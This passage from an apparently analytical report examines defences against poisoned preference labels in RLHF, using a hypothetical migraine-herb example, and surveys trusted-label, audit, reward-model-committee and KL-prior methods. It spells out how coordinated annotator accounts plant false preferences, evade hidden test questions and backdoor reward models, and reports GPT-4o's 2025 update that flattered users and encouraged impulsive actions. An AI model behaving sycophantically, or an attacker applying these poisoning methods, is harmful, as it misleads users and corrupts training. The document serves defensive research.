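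### Fifteen trusted labels

Choosing from the list takes few trusted labels. Suppose two candidate reward functions survive, and the developer asks careful annotators only about pairs on which the two disagree. If each label sides with the right candidate 80% of the time, a majority of 15 labels picks the wrong one with probability

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{15}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{15-k} \approx 0.004$$

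or about 0.4%. With five labels, the risk is about 6%. It also rises if the question is harder. When careful annotators side with the right candidate only 65% of the time, a majority of 15 fails about 11% of the time. For longer lists, Charikar and colleagues expect the number of verified points to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length, because each point can count for or against every candidate at once.

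The calculation assumes that label errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because the annotators had the same training, 15 labels are only about as informative as six independent ones.

Fifteen trusted labels would have almost no effect as extra votes. In the migraine example, 280 planted votes put the false answer ahead by 320 to 160. Adding fifteen trusted labels, split 12 to 3 for the true answer, would change that to 323 to 172. The labels have far more influence when they are used to choose between two complete reward functions, because the losing function's votes then stop counting.

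### Answer correctly or be exposed

Steinhardt and colleagues had already applied this idea to crowdsourcing. In their model, workers rate randomly assigned items, and at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the workers are reliable. A manager wants to find the best items and can rate a few personally. Reliable workers roughly agree on the ranking, so they form one large cluster. At most $1/\alpha$ separate clusters can be that large, or four if a quarter of the workers are reliable. The manager compares each cluster with the personal ratings and keeps the one that matches best.

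Two workers rarely rate the same items, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. It fills in the missing ratings by finding a small number of patterns that explain most of the table. The manager rates items only after the crowd has finished, so the attackers can't adapt their answers to the manager's.

The manager and each worker don't have to rate more items as the number of workers grows, as long as the number of items grows no faster. But the workload can still be large. The manager needs to give on the order of $1/(\beta\epsilon^2)$ ratings and each worker $1/(\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4)$, where $\beta$ is the fraction of items to select and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss in quality. If $\alpha$ is 0.25 and $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.1, the manager needs to give about 1,000 ratings and each worker more than six million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Steinhardt and colleagues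 say the number of ratings per worker can probably be reduced.

Zeng and Shen use trusted answers to remove dishonest workers. They study classification, where every item has a correct label. The algorithm shows an item to a group of workers and accepts the majority's answer if the majority is large enough. Otherwise it asks a trusted expert, removes the workers who disagreed with the expert, and starts again.

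Suppose 30% of workers are honest and make mistakes at most 1% of the time. Even if every attacker lies, wrong answers should make up no more than about 70% of the total. To allow for chance, the algorithm accepts only majorities of about 93% or more. Attackers therefore have to answer correctly to avoid triggering a check, and they risk removal if they lie. With these numbers, each trusted answer removes at least 3.7% of the workers, few of them honest. About 20 trusted answers are enough to make honest workers a clear majority, however many items there are to label.

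The proof is hard to apply to preference data because it requires honest workers to have an error rate below $\alpha/16$, which is less than 2% when 30% of workers are honest. In *WebGPT*, researchers and contractors disagreed on 26% of comparisons. On a pair that splits honest people 80 to 20, a single trusted answer could remove a fifth of the honest annotators. Zeng and Shen also have a version that needs fewer labels because it uses comparisons between items, but it has the same limit on errors. Steinhardt and colleagues' method can work even when reliable raters match the manager's verdict only 60% of the time, though with a weaker guarantee.

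Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, show how small the honest group can be in principle. If each person judges $r$ random items and honest people are wrong with probability $p$, a fixed number of verified answers is enough to recover almost all the correct answers as long as

$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}$$

If each person judges ten items and honest people make no mistakes, it is enough for one person in 1,000 to be honest. If honest people get 20% of their judgments wrong, about one person in 110 must be honest. However, the number of people needed grows like the number of items raised to the power $r$, where $r$ is the number of items each person judges. For 1,000 items and ten judgments each, that is $10^{30}$ people. The result shows that the data still contains the information despite the dishonest people, but nobody could collect that much data.

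### Anchor labels in the training loss

A developer can also add trusted judgments to the loss that the reward model minimises during training. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) do this in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, using labels that rate single answers as poor, middling or good. They aimed to represent honest disagreement better, but their method has the same form as an anchor against attackers.

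Their reward model predicts two numbers for each answer, an average reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ that measures how much opinions vary. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Preference pairs alone can't determine these numbers. Doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to every $r$.

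The anchor labels fix the scale by placing each answer relative to two thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 16% chance of exceeding 2. Only a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 fit both figures. Training minimises the usual preference loss plus $\lambda$ times an anchor loss, which is large when the model assigns a low probability to the anchor label's category.

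In the main experiments, the anchor labels came from Skywork, an existing reward model, or from DeepSeek's language models. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the MultiPref dataset, these labels raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 73% to between 78% and 82%. Using half as many labels gave nearly the same improvement. On a second benchmark, the Skywork anchors lowered accuracy from 58% to 56%.

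Fang and colleagues also tested bad anchors in a simulation with artificial prompts and answers. They randomly changed up to 40% of the anchor labels to a different category. The reward model became gradually less accurate but still did better than the same model without anchors.

This is encouraging for a developer whose trusted annotators are sometimes careless. Random changes leave the correct category the most common, at 60% against 20% for each of the others. An attacker who changed only the labels about one subject could make a wrong category the most common there, but the simulation didn't include such an attack. It also didn't corrupt the preference labels, and testing a defence against poisoned preferences requires good anchors and bad preferences. The simulation gave the anchor loss a weight of at most 0.01, which may be too little to resist a coordinated attack.

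### Lying about one subject only

The most serious problem for a trusted set is an attacker who behaves well on every subject except one. In the migraine example, only one pair in 500 is about the herb. A developer who draws trusted pairs at random needs about 7,500 to get 15 such pairs. A smaller set might contain none, and the planted preference would then pass every check.

Like the error bound for R3M, the theorems about trusted data don't rule this out, because they allow a small share of errors. An allowance of 1% would cover five subjects the size of migraine. Meister and Valiant give an example in which a few wrong items are consistent with all the crowd's judgments, so ruling out such errors requires checking nearly every item.

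Hidden test questions are the usual way to keep annotators honest, since anyone who wants to pass has to treat every pair as a possible test. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions should have clear answers and look like the other questions. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred, because annotators can defeat a system more easily when it has very few.

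To find clear questions, they select the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts then filter them. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model agreed with human labels on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. In their experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, mistakes on these hidden questions were a better sign of poor work elsewhere than mistakes on obvious checks such as "Please select the first option".

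An attacker who targets one topic could still pass. If the developer draws 100 test questions uniformly at random from the dataset, there is an 82% chance that none is about migraine. Test questions also need clear answers, so an attacker could use a public reward model to guess which pairs might be tests, answer those honestly, and lie on the close ones, which are also the easiest to reverse.

In a random audit, an expert labels a random sample of each annotator's work, and the developer compares the two sets of labels. This requires no clear answers or advance preparation. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated that detecting an annotator who sometimes guesses takes 100 to 500 pairs per annotator on three of the four preference datasets they studied, even if the developer uses an ideal test and knows how the population would vote. They conclude that if an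 annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, checking a few hundred of them every week is infeasible.

Honest people often disagree, which makes it hard to detect guessing by comparing annotators with an expert. On pairs that split honest people 80 to 20, a careful annotator agrees with a careful expert 68% of the time. Someone who tosses a coin on a fifth of the pairs agrees 64% of the time, a difference that is hard to detect in a small sample. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest showing annotators the same pair twice instead. That catches guessing more cheaply, but a liar who remembers what they are targeting will give the same false answer both times.

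Audits work much better when the developer knows which subject to check. On a subject where honest people favour A by 80 to 20, an attacker who always picks B agrees with the expert only 20% of the time. Flagging anyone who agrees with the expert on fewer than five of ten pairs about the subject would catch about 97% of such attackers and wrongly flag about 6% of honest annotators. This doesn't work against 121 accounts that each vote once, because no account has ten votes to check. The developer can still collect 15 trusted labels on the subject without working out which accounts are lying.

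A developer still has to choose which subjects to check. Zeng and Shen's rule sends an item to the expert when the majority is narrow, so it would flag migraine after the basic attack, when the vote is 161 to 160. To reach the 93% majority in the earlier example, the attackers would need almost 2,000 votes instead of 121. But honest people are often split too, so the rule would send most preference pairs to the expert. The developer might do better to look for subjects where the balance of votes has changed suddenly, or where a mistake would do the most harm.

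Checking every subject may even be practical. If the 100,000 pairs were divided into 500 subjects of 200 pairs each, 15 trusted labels per subject would total 7,500, or 7.5% of the dataset. But real datasets include many subjects with only a handful of pairs, and developers might divide the data into subjects differently from attackers. An expert who sees only ordinary prompts would also never test a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase.

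### Who chooses the trusted people

Someone also has to decide whose judgments to trust. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company able to afford enough experts for thorough audits could have them do the annotation instead, and would then face the problem of "how to assess the expert". Testing experts against other experts raises the same question about the second group. At some point, the developer has to trust people for reasons outside the data, such as their qualifications or a long working relationship.

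In the theory, the trusted people define what counts as a correct answer. Meister and Valiant describe a company that has a large customer survey and wants to know what students like. The survey doesn't record who is a student, so the company hires a few students to rate a small number of products, and the algorithm uses their ratings to find students' preferences in the survey. If the company hired pensioners instead, the same algorithm would look for pensioners' preferences in the same data. In preference training, the algorithm would treat whichever group resembles the trusted annotators as honest, so the trusted annotators' values matter as well as their competence.

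A developer could ask several neurologists about the migraine herb and fairly easily defend choosing them. It is harder to say who should decide how blunt a chatbot should be or how it should discuss abortion.

An attacker can corrupt a small trusted set by controlling only a few labels. Someone who needed 121 accounts to reverse the migraine preference would need only eight of the 15 trusted labels to overrule the correction. If one neurologist supplied all 15, bribing that person would be enough. Dividing the labels among 15 people who don't know one another makes this much harder, but the developer then has to find and check 15 people for every subject that needs specialist knowledge.

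## The case for independent reward models and AI judges

Collecting careful human judgments on every subject is expensive, but a reward model can score every pair in a dataset at little cost. A developer can therefore check each label against reward models trained on other people's preferences. Attackers among the developer's own annotators did not influence those models, so the models can serve as an anchor.

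### How the check works

The developer scores both answers in a pair with an outside reward model or an AI judge (a language model prompted to rate answers), then compares the scores with the human label. If the annotator's preferred answer scores higher, the developer keeps the label. If it scores lower, the developer can remove the pair, flip the label or give it less weight.

In the migraine example, honest annotators favour answer A by 160 to 40 and attackers add 121 votes for B. Suppose an outside model scores A higher on 80% of these pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to who labelled them. If the developer removes every label that conflicts with the model's scores, 128 votes for A and about 32 for B remain, so A again leads by four to one. If the developer instead halves the weight of those labels, A leads by 144 to 97.

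If honest annotators cast $a$ votes for the better answer and $b$ for the worse one, and the outside model is right on a fraction $q$ of the pairs, attackers facing removal need more than

$$a\,\frac{q}{1-q} - b$$

votes. With $q$ at 0.5 this comes to 120, the same as with no check. It rises to 600 when $q$ is 0.8 and to 1,400 when $q$ is 0.9. But a model that is right on only 40% of the pairs helps the attackers, who then need just 67 votes.

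Flipping is risky because it changes every label that contradicts the model's verdict, so all the labels end up matching the model and the annotators have no influence. If the model is right on 40% of the migraine pairs, flipping turns A's honest lead of 160 to 40 into a loss of 80 to 120, even with no attackers. Removal keeps only the labels on which the human and the model agree, so A would still lead by 64 to 24.

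A committee of models makes fewer mistakes than one model if the members err independently. Suppose each of six models is right 75% of the time, and the developer rejects a label when at least four of them disagree with it. The committee catches 83% of wrong labels and rejects only 4% of correct ones, whereas a single model catches 75% of wrong labels and rejects 25% of correct ones. If the developer requires all six to disagree, the committee almost never rejects a correct label but catches only 18% of wrong ones.

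Real models share errors. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 ranked a biased answer best and an unbiased one worst, models from two other companies agreed more than 99% of the time.

### Models that have learned the attack

The check is much weaker if the models doing it learned from the suspect labels. With 280 planted votes in the migraine data, a reward model trained on that data favours B by two to one. It conflicts with the 160 honest votes for A, and a developer who trusted it would delete them. Training eight such models from different random starting points wouldn't help much, since all eight would learn from the same 320 votes for B.

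An experiment with image generators shows that a reward model can learn to favor what an attacker planted in its training data. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned 2% of the preference pairs so that a chosen word in the prompt would add an unrequested feature to the picture, such as blood whenever someone asked for an accident. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, reward models trained on clean data scored the blood well below 0.5, while those trained on the poisoned data scored it above 0.8. A developer who used the poisoned models to audit the dataset would have seen nothing unusual in the planted labels.

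Even so, models trained on suspect data can filter out random errors, because random errors don't teach them anything consistent. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, train two reward models side by side and have each choose the other's training data. For every batch of pairs, the procedure is:

1. Each model calculates how strongly it agrees with each label.
2. Each model selects the pairs it agrees with most. If the developer thinks 40% of labels are wrong, it selects 60% of the batch.
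3. Each model then trains on the pairs that the other one selected.

The exchange matters because a model that picks its own training data tends to reinforce its mistakes. A version in which each model reviewed itself did worse. Zhang and colleagues also order the pairs from easy to hard, which keeps the two models at a similar level.

They tested the method with 3-billion-parameter Llama models, randomly flipping 40% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. On RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, ordinary training scored 64.42% and peer review 74.36%. On held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, the improvement was much smaller, from 59.99% to 61.12%.

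Peer review raised the RewardBench score from 66.53% to 77.63% when no labels were flipped, a slightly larger gain than at 40% noise. The gain at 40% noise is therefore only partly evidence that the method resists added errors. The method seems to help mainly by steering training away from confusing pairs, which were already common in the original dataset.

Zhang and colleagues mention malicious attacks as a possible source of wrong labels, but their experiments used only random flips. With 280 coordinated votes on one subject, both models would probably learn to score B higher, and each would then exclude the honest labels from the other's training.

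### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) is the broadest comparison of these methods so far. Its benchmark, PrefCleanBench, covers 13 ways of cleaning preference data and four public datasets, some labelled by people and some by AI. For each combination, Yeh and Li trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to imitate the preferred answers and then applied DPO. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained model's answers.

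Their committee consisted of six public reward models ranked near the top of RewardBench. In one set of methods, they rejected a label when more than half of the committee disagreed with it, and in another, only when all six did. The single AI judge was GPT-4o. For the "reward gap" methods, they trained eight models on the dataset they were examining and rejected the labels those models supported least.

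The other five methods don't use the reward models. Two of them keep about 6,000 prompts chosen for complexity or variety. The other three use a measure of how much the prompt helps a language model predict the answer. The table gives the average reward after training, and higher is better.

| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
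| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Whole committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Whole committee, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| One AI judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| One AI judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
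| Complex prompts only | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Varied prompts only | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Prompt usefulness, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difference in usefulness, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Difference in usefulness, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removing the labels that most of the committee rejected gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. Flipping labels based only on GPT-4o's judgments lowered the average reward on all four.

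The winning method also worked fairly well with other training algorithms and base models. Yeh and Li tried it with seven other algorithms, and it raised the average reward in 26 of 28 comparisons. With four other base models, it did so in 11 of 16. All five failures with those models were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2, where the gains had been small to begin with.

The committee may remove most pairs for reasons other than wrong labels. Many of the 50 rejected HelpSteer2 pairs that Yeh and Li read had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Flipping the label can't repair such a pair. Keeping only complex prompts, which doesn't require checking labels, also raised the average reward on three of the datasets. An attacker's pair could easily have a clear prompt and two well-written answers, so the committee would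 have to detect it from the label alone.

Yeh and Li's explanation for why the committee beat the single judge is less convincing. They found that the two often differed on pairs where both answers were harmful. A single judge has to pick one answer, so it keeps about half of these pairs. The committee splits, which they argue makes it more likely to reject them. But if six models voted at random, four or more would reject the label only 34% of the time, compared with about 50% for a single judge. The committee's advantage more likely comes from making fewer mistakes on ordinary pairs.

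The majority rule removes every label that the unanimous rule removes, plus those that most but not all of the committee rejects. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the unanimous rule cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while the majority rule raised it to 8.48. This result is hard to explain by label quality, and swings this large suggest that small differences between methods in the table don't mean much.

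The evidence that this method would stop attackers has two limits. The wrong labels in the benchmark were errors already in the datasets, and none came from an attacker. Models also measured the success of the cleaning, and the reward model that scored the answers may share the committee's preferences. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench had the same base model or very similar training data.

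Yeh and Li also measured how often GPT-4o rated the answers of a model trained on cleaned data at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data. Flipping labels based on GPT-4o's judgments scored above 50% on every dataset by this measure, even though the average reward fell. Ties count as successes, which inflates every method's score, and GPT-4o was in effect judging a model trained on its own verdicts. However, Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 50 examples and found significant agreement. They acknowledge that without known correct labels, they can't say what share of bad labels each method caught or how many good ones it discarded.

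### Stretching a small set of human judgments

A developer can guide AI judges with a trusted set of human-verified labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues did this at Skywork AI to build a dataset of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They call the human-verified labels "gold" and the AI labels "silver".

The human annotators followed a detailed protocol. They had to use a search engine when a label depended on a fact, and have the code run when a label depended on whether the code worked. They could consult AI models but not leave the decision to them.

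The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. It then searched the unverified data for pairs similar to those on which the reward model had done badly. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, the search fetched up to eight similar pairs. For one it got right, the number was

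$$\lceil 8\,(1-p) \rceil$$

where $p$ is the probability the reward model gave the correct label, so a hesitant 0.6 led to four pairs and a confident 0.9 to only one. Several AI models then labelled the new pairs, with similar gold examples in their prompts to show them how careful humans had decided. The team combined repeated answers from each model, and then the answers of different models, to reduce any one model's bias.

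The second stage needed no further human work. It kept pairs whose existing labels matched the best reward model's confident predictions. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, also guided the selection. 26 million of the 40 million pairs went into training.

One of the resulting reward models, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, ahead of the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. In tests that left out parts of the procedure, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that both the human labels and the human guidance of the AI judges contributed to the result.

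This makes a small trusted set more useful, because each verified label can influence many AI labels on similar pairs. If a developer has 15 trusted labels on migraine remedies, AI judges could use them to recheck every pair on the subject. But the search for weak spots starts from the gold pairs. If none of them concerns a remedy, nothing in particular directs the search to the migraine pairs, and the AI judges have no relevant example when they check those pairs. The team built the system to improve data quality and didn't test it on planted labels.

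In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels the whole dataset, and a reward model trained on those labels then scores every pair. Labels that the scores clearly support are usually right. Human annotators label the pairs whose scores are inconclusive or contradict the AI label, except for the most extreme contradictions, where the system flips the label automatically. After several rounds on two public datasets, the labels were about as accurate as full human annotation, with people labelling only 6 to 7% of the pairs.

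For a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that means 6,000 or 7,000 human labels. A developer could afford to hire known, well-paid people to provide all of them and exclude anonymous accounts. However, each of those people would have more influence, because they decide the pairs on which the models are unsure and the reward model learns from their corrections. The method also assumes that the AI model's judgments broadly match the annotators' preferences. Xu and colleagues check this by showing people a sample of the labels the system is most confident about, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data.

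### The missing test against attackers

No one appears to have published a test of a committee of outside reward models against poisoned preference labels. Yang and colleagues describe a wider gap in research on defending RLHF against adversarial attacks when the preference data is collected in advance, especially attacks that steer the model toward a chosen target.

The closest direct test involves one model and a different kind of attack. Duan and colleagues trained a reward model on clean image preferences and used it to look for pairs they had poisoned. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, it caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned ones, compared with the 5% that random guessing would have caught.

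This attack was unusually hard to catch because the labels were accurate. The attackers altered an attractive picture too slightly for people to notice, but the image-recognition system inside the reward model misidentified it as containing the target feature. They then paired it with a worse picture. In a small test, human annotators preferred the altered picture in about 92% of pairs, as the attackers wanted, and flagged fewer than 1% as suspicious. Checking for labels that contradict an outside model catches little when both that model and honest people would choose the same label.

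The result therefore applies more to attackers who supply the answers than to those who only vote dishonestly on them. Changes to text are also harder to hide than changes to pixels. In the migraine example, the attackers have to vote for a false statement, and a reward model with some medical knowledge could detect the error.

In early work on text, however, *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that poisoned preferences were hard to detect and that looking for them was an ineffective defence. Training the reward model and the policy on different data weakened the attack more.

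*EST-PRM* (2026) tested several models together, but on altered answers instead of false labels. The attacks target reward models that score each step of a chain of reasoning, and change the chain to earn a higher score, for instance by adding steps. Using several models to help flag altered chains gave an AUROC of 0.72, meaning that a randomly chosen altered chain looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one 72% of the time. This was the most balanced of the three simple defences in the study, but it missed many altered chains.

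### How user feedback outweighed another signal in GPT-4o

An anchor can also fail because the developer gives it too little weight. OpenAI described something similar, with no attacker involved, in its account of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept the model from flattering users too much. The company called this an early assessment and didn't say what the primary signal consisted of.

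As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the users' signal scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5 points. With the same scores but equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.25 points.

A developer could guard against this by limiting how far the users' signal can move the total. If that signal adds at most 2 points to the gap between two answers and has 20% of the weight, it can contribute at most 0.4, which isn't enough to overturn the primary signal's 0.8. This would hold for any number of fake accounts, but also for any number of sincere users who had noticed an error in the primary signal.

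OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI wrote in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

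The checks before launch missed the problem partly because one of them relied on the same kind of evidence as the new signal. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, tracking their clicks, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them. The company's automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve launches measured sycophancy.

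Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were a small, trusted group separate from the ordinary feedback, but OpenAI overruled them because users seemed to like the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the user numbers look good.

### Rewards that a program can check

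For some tasks, a program can check an answer without relying on human preferences. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or run a piece of code against a set of tests. A proof checker can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from the ones before it. These results can serve as anchors because they don't depend on how many annotators disagree with them.

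Sanderson and colleagues describe a typical method for training on such a reward, in which the model writes several answers to the same problem, a fixed rule scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. They note that this method's resistance to poisoning can fail if the developer spreads the work over many computers it doesn't control, because whoever runs those computers can submit poisoned answers.

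The rule also depends on the solutions and tests it uses, so an outsider can still mislead the model by contributing problems with wrong solutions, or tests that pass faulty code. A program also checks only what its author thought to check. The insecure code in Hillel and colleagues' experiment could have passed any test that checked only for correct output. A developer can add a security scan, but it catches only the kinds of flaw it looks for.

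Many answers are partly checkable. When a student asks for help with an equation, a program can confirm the solution but not whether the explanation was clear or pitched at the right level. A developer could use the program to check correctness and use human labels only to choose among correct answers. Annotators could then still distort the style of the explanation, but they couldn't get a wrong solution chosen over a correct one.

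No such program exists for most of what people ask a chatbot. Liu, Zeng and colleagues point out that simple rules often can't capture complex human preferences, so developers still need reward models. Whether a herb cures migraine is a factual question, but no test suite can answer it. A developer could have an AI judge compare each answer with medical guidelines, which would help against the 121 planted votes. Someone would still have to choose the guidelines and decide how bluntly to tell a person in pain that the remedy doesn't work.

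## The case for the pretrained model as a prior

A language model learns from trillions of words before anyone compares two of its answers, and most of those words were written by people with no interest in training it. The larger of the two preference datasets that *Best-of-Venom* poisoned has 349,000 pairs, which is less than 200 million words even at 500 words a pair. Textbooks, patient forums and news reports contain far more human judgment about migraine remedies than the 200 honest labels in the migraine example, and annotators can't change any of it. On this view, the pretrained model is already an anchor, and the developer only has to keep the final model close to it.

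The pretrained model can limit annotators' influence in three ways. The KL penalty discourages the policy from diverging from the reference policy. The reward model usually starts from a pretrained model's weights, so it begins with some knowledge of the subject. Developers can also add terms to the training loss that preserve the base model's language ability.

### How the penalty limits a false reward

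For each prompt, the policy divides a total probability of 1 among the possible answers. Training looks for the division that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

At the best division, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ must be the same for every answer:

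$$r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta = c$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained policy is therefore proportional to the reference policy times the exponential of the reward divided by the penalty strength. For two answers, $Z$ cancels, which leaves the earlier odds formula in logarithmic form:

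$$\ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)} + \frac{r(B) - r(A)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy makes the false answer B 1,000 times less likely than the true answer A. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so attackers need a reward gap of $6.9\beta$ in favor of B to make the two equally likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that gap is 0.69, which a reward model learns from a two-to-one majority of votes for B.

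In the migraine example, with 160 honest votes to 40, that takes 280 planted votes. In general, if honest annotators cast $a$ votes for the true answer and $b$ for the false one, and the reference policy favours the true answer by $K$ to one, the attackers need

$$n = a K^{\beta} - b$$

votes to make the answers equally likely. The table shows the result for $K = 1{,}000$.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Reward gap needed | Share of votes needed | Planted votes needed |
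|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 53% | 144 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 67% | 280 |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 80% | 597 |
| 0.5 | 3.45 | 97% | 5,020 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 99.9% | 159,960 |

According to *GAW-PO* (2026), developers commonly set $\beta$ to about 0.1 when training with DPO, because a much weaker penalty can badly degrade the model. At that setting, a prior of 1,000 to one raises the number of votes attackers need from about 120 to 280, but someone who can open 120 accounts can probably open 280. *GAW-PO* also proposes a way of weighting words in training that remains stable with $\beta$ as low as 0.002 and gives better benchmark scores as the penalty weakens. A developer who lowered $\beta$ to 0.002 would lose almost all the prior's protection, since 123 votes would then be enough.

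The prior protects most when the reference policy is confident and the penalty is strong, and least on new topics. If a company launched a supplement last month, the reference policy's training data contains nothing about it, and the policy may assign equal probability to "it works" and "it doesn't". $K$ is then 1, and the attackers only have to outvote the honest annotators. If there are no honest votes on the supplement, a handful of planted votes will be unanimous, and the reward model can learn a gap far larger than 0.69. This fits Hillel and colleagues' finding that a poisoned model's open answers mostly reverted to what it had learned before the poisoning.

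Nika and colleagues reach a similar theoretical conclusion. Part of their upper bound on the number of pairs needed grows with the square of $\beta$ and with the target policy's distance from the reference policy. This bound, like their bound for training without a penalty, shows only that this many pairs are enough.

Some training methods limit attackers in the same way without a penalty. *Best-of-Venom* had a model write 32 answers to each prompt and trained it on the one the reward model scored highest. This method can't reward an answer the model never writes. Every attack succeeded when the model already mentioned the attacker's chosen brand or subject, with the desired slant, in more than 5.3% of its answers before this stage. At that rate, a set of 32 answers has an 82% chance of containing at least one such mention, compared with about 3% at a rate of one in 1,000. *Best-of-Venom*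 infers from its results that poisoning only the reward model would probably fail unless the clean model already produced the target fairly often, but its main experiments poisoned both models.

### The cost to honest corrections

Suppose a large trial published after pretraining shows that the herb does cure migraine. Honest annotators read about it and now prefer "it works" by four to one, but the reference policy is still 1,000 times as likely to say "it doesn't". With $\beta$ at 0.1, the trained model gives the correct answer about 1,000 times as often as the outdated one. With $\beta$ at 0.2, it gives the two about equally often. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it still gives the outdated answer more than 98% of the time.

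The penalty sets a share of the vote that any change has to reach. At a strength of 0.5, that share is 97%, and honest people rarely agree that closely on questions worth asking. Collecting more labels doesn't help if annotators keep splitting four to one, because the learned reward gap stays the same. By contrast, honest annotators can eventually outnumber an anchor that works like a fixed block of extra votes.

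Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that when the reference policy is wrong by a large enough margin, the best policy under the penalty still favours the answer people rejected. They also argue that DPO can get stuck partway, because its loss falls whenever the policy moves towards the preferred answer, even if the policy still gives the rejected answer more often. As the policy improves, each label has less effect on it.

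How much this matters depends on $\beta$. If the model starts with odds of 1,000 to one against the preferred answer, the weight on DPO's gradient is 0.5 at first. By the time the two answers are equally likely, the weight has fallen to 0.33 with $\beta$ at 0.1, and to 0.03 with $\beta$ at 0.5. At the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, DPO therefore slows down a little but shouldn't get stuck for this reason alone.

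Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds a margin that pushes the policy to favour the labelled winner outright. In their main comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with it had a 32.6% win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 28.9% with DPO. But the method assumes that the labels are right. The margin is largest where the reference policy assigns an answer a very low probability, so it gives the most help to an attacker promoting an implausible falsehood. A developer who uses the method to correct the reference policy's mistakes also loses protection against planted labels.

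### The reward model's starting weights

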